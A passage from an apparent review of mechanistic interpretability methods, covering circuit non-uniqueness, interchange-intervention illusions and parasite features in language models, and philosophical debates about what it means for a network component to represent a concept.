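The best test used a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks of varying sizes for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

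They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on *indirect object identification*, the task with two names from the earlier Pythia experiments. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The low score between families matches earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two. However, the families also differ in other ways, such as their training data, which could also lower the score.

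Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only when compression is low. They bound the distance between two interpretations by the sum of each one's compression, the difference in activations and some error terms. If an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it, we can learn little about it from similar activations.

If the method works, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. They would still have to interpret the small model, and Congruity doesn't show which component carries a concept in either model.

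### Evidence from larger networks

The networks and tasks in these searches are tiny. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 working circuits. Each also works when joined to the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many.

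In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 on the task with two names. Their method learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more.

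Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task, but another of their results complicates this. When they removed one of the first two circuits and kept every other connection, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance. The connections they kept included all but 96 of those in the other circuit, which works perfectly in isolation. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal or the remaining ones interfere, so a circuit that works in isolation may not be what the whole network relies on.

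Circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. They suggest that the search picks at random from a set of equivalent circuits. Their tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports rival circuits that were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test whether circuits are interchangeable in each case.

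The results also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied between examples of the same task.

An exhaustive search is still possible in a language model if it covers only a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons. The questions had two steps. In one, the model had to work out "Simba" before it could answer "Scar". Copying the neurons' activations from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba".

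| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In 17 of the 28 successful cases, no single neuron was essential. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data. The search covered only the 12 neurons, so it may have missed alternatives that use others.

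In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a smaller model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons mattered for the answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

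## Constructed cases of misleading intervention results

One of the successful exchanges in Network 2 looks suspicious. The inputs (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) produce the hidden values (2, 0) and (2, 2), which differ only in the idle unit g2. Yet copying the value along the direction (1, 1) from the second input into the first changes the output from 2 to 3, as the algorithm predicts for S.

To see how this happens, we can write an exchange along a direction v of length 1 as

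new activations = base + (v · (source − base)) v.

Here v is (1, 1)/√2 and the difference between source and base is (0, 2), so the exchange adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (3, 1). The exchange therefore changes g1, even though the source and base differ only in g2.

The same thing happens even in Network 1, where S has its own unit, h1. On the same two inputs, the network's hidden values are (1, 1) and (2, 0), which differ only along its idle direction, (1, −1). Copying h1 from the second input to the first gives (2, 1) and an output of 3.

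Copying h1 seems a reasonable way to test whether h1 carries a + b, and the two networks are the same network in different coordinates. So if we reject the exchange in Network 2 because it uses an inactive direction, we also have to reject copying h1. But if we accept every direction that gives the right outputs, we may conclude that a network has variables it doesn't have. Researchers have argued for both sides.

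### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that exchanging activations along a direction can make that direction act as a variable when it normally doesn't. This can happen when the direction is the sum of two others. One is *causally disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. Because the inputs differ along the disconnected direction, an exchange along the sum moves the activations along both directions, which activates the dormant one and can change the output. The effect is largest when the two directions have equal weight.

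Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h2 + h3. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third passes x to the output. Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0) with the source's changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h3 from the source also gives 5. But no input produces (3, 2, 1), because h2 is 0 for every input.

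Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this task. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, write a signal to the *residual stream*, a running total to which every part of the model adds its output. The signal indicates which of the two names came first, and heads in later layers use it.

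Layer 8 also contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in these hidden units and another in the residual stream. They then repeated each exchange without the disconnected part of the direction. For the residual stream, where no direction is strictly disconnected, they removed the part that three of the later heads do not use.

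The table shows the percentage by which each exchange reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Component exchanged | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
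| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, and exchanging the whole MLP doesn't help at all. The residual stream direction passes both tests. Subspaces of 100 dimensions give similar results.

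In a more informative control, Makelov and colleagues passed the residual stream through an MLP with random weights, learned a direction in its hidden units, and exchanged activations along that direction. They then added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference even more than the original direction did. The direction's existence therefore seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network and very little on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a signal and one that uses it.

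Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect with facts. In GPT-2 XL, exchanging activations along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this stopped working when they removed the direction's disconnected part. The effect may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction closely approximates ROME's edits and has almost no effect without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

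### Whether using an inactive direction is an error

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Activations vary along some directions as the input changes, and later layers respond to some directions, but the two sets need not match. A direction that faithfully represents a concept will therefore usually have a disconnected part, as h1 does in Network 1.

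Wu and colleagues support this with the network that copies x. Even h3, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that an exchange along this vector has only 20% of the original effect, so a base input of 1 and a source input of 5 give an output of 1.8.

But this figure depends on the vector's length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and the formula for an exchange uses the vector twice, so the effect shrinks to about 0.45², or 20% of its full size. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as exchanging a subspace requires, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect under this test,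 so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network.

Network 2 is a better example for their argument. Without its disconnected part, the direction (1, 1) is the unit g1, and copying g1 fails on half of the pairs in which S differs. So a direction that corresponds to a single unit in Network 1 fails the test, even with the correct scaling.

Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. They show that in rotated coordinates, the suspicious direction in their small network becomes the one that passes x to the output, while one of the other two directions becomes disconnected and the other dormant. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP units with the residual stream, and that different parts of a model seem to do different jobs. This is a reasonable argument for respecting the boundaries between components, but it rests on an assumption about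 how networks work.

The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the numbers. GPT-2 answers 91.6% of these questions correctly, so Wu and colleagues regard an exchange that switches 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference can fall by half while behaviour stays the same, for example when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component may matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

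Wu and colleagues' objection to the facts experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction supports the algorithm "return the source's answer", and a large layer probably contains some direction that can do that.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, they got an IIA of about 70% in layer 8's residual stream and 4% in its MLP. These results are close to the original figures, so the two groups mostly agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues are right that having an inactive part doesn't discredit a direction. But they don't discuss the control with random weights, which shows that an effect on the output can be weak evidence about what a component does.

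### A gender neuron that seems to control verb number

Sutter and colleagues describe a wider class of spurious results, which they call *parasite features*. A parasite feature links a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two classes, to a *steering direction*, which changes the output predictably. The network itself doesn't use the discriminative direction to control the steering direction.

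One constructed case starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The modified model has one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the original. The example uses the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

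To put numbers on this, suppose one direction, n, is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model chooses a plural verb when n is above 0. If q is the added neuron, "the man" gives (n, q) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (−1, 1). An exchange under an invertible linear map has the form

new activations = base + (r · (source − base)) w,  with r · w = 1.

We measure the difference between source and base along r, then add w times that difference to the base. With r = (0, 1), w = (1, 1), "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the difference along r is 2, so the new activations are (−1, −1) + (2, 2) = (1, 1). The model now produces a plural verb, so gender seems to control number.

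A rotation is more limited because r and w must be the same. An exchange along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activations only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. But if the neuron's values were −2 and 2, the same exchange would move n to 1, and the rotation would also find the false feature.

### Conditions for linear maps and rotations

Sutter and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can find parasite features under fairly mild conditions. The discriminative and steering directions must not be parallel. The other conditions use five quantities:

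- *disc*: every input lies more than this far from zero along the discriminative direction, with the two classes on opposite sides.
- *spread*: the largest difference along that direction between two inputs of the same class.
- *steer*: how far from zero the activations must be along the steering direction to guarantee one output or the other.
- *max*: the largest distance from zero of any input along the steering direction.
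- *gap*: the smallest distance between any input and a steering threshold.

Let k be the amount by which the activations move along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. A suitable map exists if some k satisfies

(max + steer)/(2 × disc) < k < gap/spread.

The lower limit ensures that an exchange between classes crosses the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that an exchange within a class doesn't. In the gender example, the lower limit is 1/2 and there is no upper limit because the spread is zero. The linear map used k = 1. With perpendicular directions, a rotation can't make k larger than 1/2, so the rotation only reached the boundary.

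For rotations, the theorem requires *disc* to be greater than *max + steer*, and the combined spread along both directions to be less than twice the gap. A rotation can't amplify a small difference, so the classes must already be far apart. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore makes parasite features less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, a condition the theorem doesn't list. The model with the gender neuron doesn't meet this condition, because it gives "the woman" a singular verb, while the false hypothesis predicts a plural. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the model's ordinary answers would reveal this error, but it wouldn't reveal a false algorithm whose answers match the model's.

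### Experiments on agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues tested both situations in real language models. They used DAS with a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They then exchanged one of those two coordinates.

Every subject in the agreement task was singular. The researchers trained the map so that swapping a masculine subject for a feminine one would shift the odds towards a plural verb, while swapping subjects of the same gender would leave the odds unchanged. They trained on 400 pairs and tested on 50 new ones. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers, and rotations had a weaker effect.

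They repeated the experiment in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best exchange multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other form by about 17 with the flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, it multiplied them by about 12 with the flexible map and about 13 with a rotation. A rotation can therefore link gender to verb number quite strongly, although a shift in the odds doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preferred verb changed.

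The addition task, from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses the plausible hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps a variable for whether to carry a one into the tens column. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If so, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations had failed to locate the carry. The flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeded on 1,000 new ones. A researcher could easily conclude that rotations had been too weak and that the flexible map had found the variable.

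Sutter and colleagues made three further checks in layer 20, where the exchange worked best. They moved activations to many points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other diagonal. Moving a sum from one cluster to the other did not change its answer. When they fitted the same kind of map to real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

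Second, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. If the model relied on this plane for carrying, it should have got many sums wrong. The small drop is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Third, they trained maps that used the carry to change the answer by n, for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones column carries, yet each map was at least 96.6% accurate. The success with 10 is therefore little evidence that the model uses this direction to carry. These results don't show that the model has no carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model might encode one non-linearly.

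### Why independence is hard to define

Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's cases as a special kind of parasite feature, in which the first direction has no effect on the output and the second is inactive on normal inputs. In other parasite features, the first (discriminative) direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model, and the second (steering) direction can be one that the model uses all the time. In the gender example, the exchange even produces (1, 1), the state for "the women". The two directions may also concern different concepts, such as gender and number.

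According to the definition, the fault in a parasite feature is that the two directions are "causally independent", not that it uses an inactive direction or an abnormal state. Sutter and colleagues admit that they use this phrase informally. They offer two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, and moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the decision that the steering direction controls.

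Neither sign settles the difficult cases. The first applies to gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but not to the addition task, where a carry and a change of 10 are closely related. The second can be misleading even in a small network. Suppose we give Network 2 only inputs where a = b, so that S is 0 or 2. Then g2 separates the two values of S, but g1 controls the output and changing g2 doesn't affect it. If the second sign were enough, S would be a parasite feature in Network 2, even though it has its own unit in Network 1.

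One direction in a network may also influence another, with a later step cancelling the influence. The two directions then act independently overall but fail the second test. We can't say whether the network "really" links them without some view of which internal steps count as its mechanism, and that is often what the experiment was meant to find out.

### Which checks separate the cases

We can still ask which tests give different results for S in Network 2 and for the suspicious cases.

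| Test | S in Network 2 | MLP direction in GPT-2 | Gender neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new inputs | Yes | Yes, but the effect is partial | Yes |
| Works without its disconnected part | Only on half of the pairs where S differs | Mostly not | No |
| Creates only states that occur normally | Yes | No | Yes, in the example with "the man" |
| Exchanging the whole layer works when only the concept differs | Yes | No | No |

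Testing on new inputs is less useful for detecting these cases than for detecting memorised maps, because a parasite feature passes the test if both of its directions generalise. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the MLP direction still had its effect. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map in Llama to make the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On new nouns and adjectives, exchanging the topic made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

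A test on natural activations is more informative when researchers can find inputs that differ only in the concept. For S, we can use (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), whose hidden values in Network 2 are (1, −1) and (3, 1). Swapping the values of both units changes the output from 1 to 3, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a direction. The layer 8 MLP fails this test even though its inputs differed only in the order of the names.

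This test can also mislead. Two subspaces of an MLP might each matter but cancel when a researcher exchanges the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it occurs in every MLP where such a direction can be found. In the residual stream, the test may be too easy to pass. The sums 27 + 64 and 21 + 60 have the same tens digits and the same last digit in the answer, but only the first needs a carry. Exchanging all the activations at the last token in a late layer would probably change 91 to 81, simply because those activations already determine the answer.

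A direction in the residual stream is better tested on its input and output sides separately. Makelov and colleagues did this for name order. Without using exchanges, they calculated which direction most affects the later heads' attention. Its cosine similarity to the direction DAS had found was 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would give about 0.03. They also checked that the heads known to produce the signal write to the DAS direction, and that the signal separates the two name orders along both directions. The plane in the addition task fails this kind of test, because moving a sum between the natural clusters doesn't change its answer. The angle between the two diagonals is weaker evidence, since an invertible linear map can change angles.

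Testing a deliberately false hypothesis is probably the easiest control to add to an existing experiment. Researchers keep the model, layer, map and training procedure the same but test a hypothesis that the model almost certainly doesn't implement, such as a carry that adds 7 instead of 10. If the false hypothesis scores about as well as the real one, a high IIA doesn't support the real one. If it scores much worse, the result is more convincing, provided that the false hypothesis was equally easy to fit. Adding 7 is a fair comparison for adding 10, but a hypothesis that predicts an effect the model can barely produce in its outputs would fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

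## Arguments about what it means to carry a concept

Two researchers could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a component carries a concept, because they may mean different things by the phrase. Philosophers have long argued about when a physical system performs a computation and when part of it represents something. Their arguments help us decide which results should count as evidence that a component carries a concept, though they can't establish what a particular network does.

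### The objection that everything computes everything

According to an early account, a physical system performs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. This condition is much too easy to meet. For example, a stone warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If a program alternates between states A and B, we can label successive temperatures A, B, A, B and so on, and the stone then counts as running the program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made this kind of objection famous.

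David Chalmers replied that the physical system must also match the computation's causal structure. A computation's state has several parts, and each needs its own counterpart in the physical system, with the same causal relations among the counterparts. The stone fails this test because a single temperature has no separate parts to affect one another.

Geiger and colleagues make this reply precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted change of coordinates. If we permit every invertible change, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies, and the objection holds again in a stronger form.

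Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that explaining a behaviour means finding what makes a difference to it and how we could change it. Any map that meets their definition gives us that control, and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They add that the strange maps are very hard to find. The experiments only partly support this, because flexible maps failed for one algorithm but fitted others well, even in networks with random weights.

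This control can amount to very little. In the copying network, the two-XOR algorithm passes the test only because the relabelling computes both XORs.

Geiger and colleagues therefore separate implementation from explanation. A network can implement an algorithm even if the algorithm explains very little about the network.

### Why generalisation matters

We usually see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training, rather than explain one fixed list of outputs. Tasks also tend to have vague boundaries. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is why we feel that some networks don't "really" run an algorithm they technically implement.

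Geiger and colleagues use the object-comparison task from the original DAS study as their example. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she does it by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, they would conclude that the state we took to represent sameness represents it only in a narrower domain.

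That conclusion may be too quick, because the fault could lie in an earlier step. In a network, researchers could check by copying the component's activations from a run on matching faces into a run on matching arrows. If this corrects the answer, the later steps still use the component as a sign of sameness, and the network has only failed to set it correctly for arrows.

There is some evidence that finding the right variables helps with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on new versions of a task, such as the price-range question with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

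Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to work only when the variables are "native" to the way the system operates. They don't define "native", and they think the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and networks and between tasks. Generalisation is also an incomplete test. Parasite features can work on new words. The copying network has only four possible inputs, so there is nothing new to predict, yet "it copies p" is plainly a better account of it than one that uses two XORs. We could explain this by saying that we have possible extensions of the network in mind, but simplicity seems to matter in its own right.

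### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues also use three criteria for representation from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding, one of the three co-authors. A component represents a property in the context of a task if:

- it carries information about the property
- the system uses that information to perform the task
- it could misrepresent the property.

In Network 1, the unit h1 meets all three criteria for a + b. If we set it to 2 on the input (0, 0, 1), it holds the wrong sum and the network gives the wrong answer. The unused unit in the three-number adder still carries information about i + j.

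The requirement of use is only as strict as the maps we allow. In the copying network, exchanging T always has the predicted effect after the relabelling, so someone who accepts the relabelling can say that the network uses T.

Errors that arise without outside interference are harder to identify. Suppose training leaves Network 1 with a fault, so that h1 is 1 instead of 2 whenever a and b are both 1. We could say that h1 represents a + b and is wrong on those inputs, or that it represents whether at least one of a and b is 1 and is never wrong. The second description fits the network perfectly, so it would score higher in any comparison based on interchange interventions. If we always chose the best-fitting description, we would never find a misrepresentation.

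Geiger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest two reasons to prefer a less accurate description. The description may be simpler, or the larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, an idea they take from Cameron Buckner. Simplicity doesn't help much with h1, because "at least one" is about as simple as a sum. But if we are training the network to add, more training will tend to move h1 towards 2, which is a reason to say that it represents a + b imperfectly. What a unit represents would then depend on its training as well as its present effects.

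A component's causal role also doesn't determine what its numbers represent. The unit h1 holds a sum whether a and b count votes or apples, so Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about names, and compare studying a network to meeting speakers of an unknown language, whose word for "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. Some structure in a network may have no human name, and researchers would have to invent one.

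### A direction said to carry sentiment

Joshi and colleagues don't try to define representation. They ask researchers to state three things:

- The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly.
- The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the network needed to measure that quantity.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart.

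The estimand determines what evidence a claim needs. An *associational* claim, such as "sentiment is decodable here", needs only observations. An *interventional* claim concerns the average effect of a change, so it needs experiments. A *counterfactual* claim concerns a particular case, so an average effect isn't enough to establish it. An example is the claim that some change to the activations would have made a model refuse a harmful request that it actually answered.

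Suppose a researcher says a direction in a language model's activations carries the sentiment of a review. For simplicity, let the activations be two numbers, s for sentiment and t for topic. Positive reviews have s = 1 and negative ones s = −1, while film reviews have t = 1 and restaurant reviews t = −1. The researcher's data contain only positive film reviews, at (1, 1), and negative restaurant reviews, at (−1, −1).

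A linear probe computes w₁s + w₂t, where s is a review's sentiment and t is its topic, both coded as numbers. If s and t are equal in every review, the probe gives the right sentiment whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so infinitely many directions (w₁, w₂) fit equally well. These include (1, 0), which depends only on sentiment, and (0, 1), which depends only on topic.

Next, the researcher adds (2, 2) to the activations of a negative restaurant review, which moves them to (1, 1). The model then classifies the review as positive. This would happen whether the model classifies reviews by s or by t, so the experiment shows that the shift changes the classification, but not that sentiment is responsible.

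The researcher then adds positive restaurant reviews, at (1, −1), and negative film reviews, at (−1, 1). Only the probe with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 classifies all four kinds correctly. Adding (2, 0) to a negative restaurant review now changes s alone. If the verdict changes but the model still classifies the review as a restaurant review, the direction controls the verdict independently of the topic. If the verdict stays the same, it probably depended on the topic.

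| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works on the original reviews | Sentiment is decodable from the activations on reviews like these | Whether the probe reads sentiment or topic, and whether the model uses either |
| Adding (2, 2) changes the verdict | This shift affects the verdict on reviews like these | Whether sentiment or topic is responsible |
| The probe and a shift in s alone both work when sentiment and topic vary separately | The direction tracks sentiment and affects the verdict without changing the topic | Other properties that vary with sentiment, other components that carry it, and new kinds of text |

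Before saying that the model represents the concept, Joshi and colleagues would also want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of data and that interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

Counterfactual claims about concepts seem exceptionally difficult to establish. To learn what a model would have said if a review had been positive, for example, we have to decide what else about the review would have been different. Counterfactual claims about activations seem less difficult, because we can rerun the model with the activation changed.

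The same problem affects claims that a component is necessary, because we have to decide what replaces it. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities, for example, seem necessary if we replace their activations with zeros, but not if we replace them with activations from other questions about capitals.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers would rather judge a component by what they can do with it. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 forum post. They argued that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would help them reach a final goal, and measure progress by the results on those tasks. The approach has had successes. Researchers have used directions in activations to make models refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play.

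Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the final goal. They cite knowledge edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that these failures are predictable if we know what the original data left unidentified.

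The review example supports part of this reply. A probe that averages s and t would work well until it was applied to a positive restaurant review. But a pragmatist could discover the problem by testing such reviews, without any theory of identifiability. The theory is useful because it helps researchers choose which reviews to test, especially when they can't sample the conditions in which people will use the model. Joshi and colleagues explain these failures after the fact, and acknowledge that their framework has yet to be tested by predicting failures in advance.

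The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Joshi and colleagues say that different tasks need different degrees of identification. A classifier with two answers can work under any affine change of coordinates, while someone who wants to edit one fact needs to isolate individual variables. A pragmatist who wants only a reliable detector of harmful requests may not care whether any component carries the concept of harmfulness. The disagreement matters when someone uses the detector's success as evidence that a component carries that concept.

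### What counts as setting a concept

To test a claim about interventions, we also have to know which actions count as interventions on the concept. Judging this by whether the results match the prediction is circular, as Jørgensen and colleagues showed for causal models in general. Their impossibility result rests on these four conditions:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
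2. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has listed.
4. An action that creates dependencies the causal graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

Under these conditions, an action that counts as setting X can never prove the model's prediction for setting X wrong. Suppose an action changes the data and counts as setting X. By condition 4, its results fit the graph, so some intervention in the model reproduces them exactly, perhaps by changing every variable at once. By condition 3, we can add this intervention to the list, and by condition 1, the action also counts as this intervention. By condition 2, the model must predict the same results for both interventions, so its prediction for setting X was correct.

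To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one condition, such as condition 2. Any action that gives a variable the required distribution then counts as an intervention on it, whatever else the action changes. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In their simplified example, the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise, and it appears from the data to rise by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. An action that raises LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 but the score by 2, so the prediction is false. Under the circular reading, this action wouldn't count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone. Raising LDL and HDL by half a unit each would count, because it raises the score by the predicted 0.5.

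However, almost any model will fail if we count every action that sets the variable, including those with side effects. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also consider counting only the simplest such action. Similarly, to learn how smoking affects the heart, we shouldn't study people who took up smoking and exercise together. But the result can depend on how we measure simplicity. In one of their examples, a figure can move to any of three places on the left, two of which give a reward. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, the chance of a reward is 2/3. If it is to take the fewest steps, the chance is 0, because the nearest place has no reward.

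Researchers who set a concept in a network, such as positive sentiment, have to choose how to set it, because many patterns of activation can mean "positive". They could make the smallest change that produces a positive reading, or copy the activations from a random positive review. The two methods may affect the rest of the model differently, so researchers should report which one they used.

Jørgensen and colleagues also criticise causal abstraction more directly. It translates low-level interventions into high-level ones, so we need to know which actions count as low-level interventions, which may require a still lower-level model. They make an exception for neural networks, where setting an activation is an unambiguous intervention and we already know the causal graph.

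The exception doesn't remove all ambiguity about concepts. Another example from Jørgensen and colleagues has a variable with four equally likely values. We can treat it as a unit that encodes reviews: 1 for a negative restaurant review, 2 for a positive restaurant review, 3 for a negative film review and 4 for a positive film review. A model with sentiment and topic as two independent variables is a τ-abstraction of this unit. Setting the unit to 1 makes the sentiment negative. If this counts as setting sentiment, the high-level model predicts that half of the reviews will still be about films, but none are. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a τ-abstraction can turn a valid causal model into an invalid one.

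Beckers and Halpern could reply that, under their rule, setting the unit to 1 sets both sentiment and topic, and the prediction for that intervention is correct. Their rule also states explicitly which actions count, as Jørgensen and colleagues ask. The two sides agree about what happens to the unit. But to claim that the unit lets us control sentiment without changing topic, we need an operation that turns 1 into 2 and 3 into 4, and setting the unit to a fixed value doesn't do that.

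Concepts that describe a whole model are even more ambiguous. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that there is no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention, or which of the model's other traits may change along with its honesty.

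Jørgensen and colleagues also disagree with Joshi and colleagues about how much identifiability achieves. In one of their examples, A affects B, and raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5. Data from separate interventions on A and B are enough to identify both variables, up to order and scale, and the arrow between them. But another possible action raises both A and B by 1. If this counts as an intervention on A, the identified model wrongly predicts a rise of 0.5 in B. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that we need assumptions about every action people might take, as well as those in the data. Joshi and colleagues could leave the extra action out of the stated intervention class. The claim would then be correct, but it wouldn't cover later changes to the model that the researchers hadn't listed.
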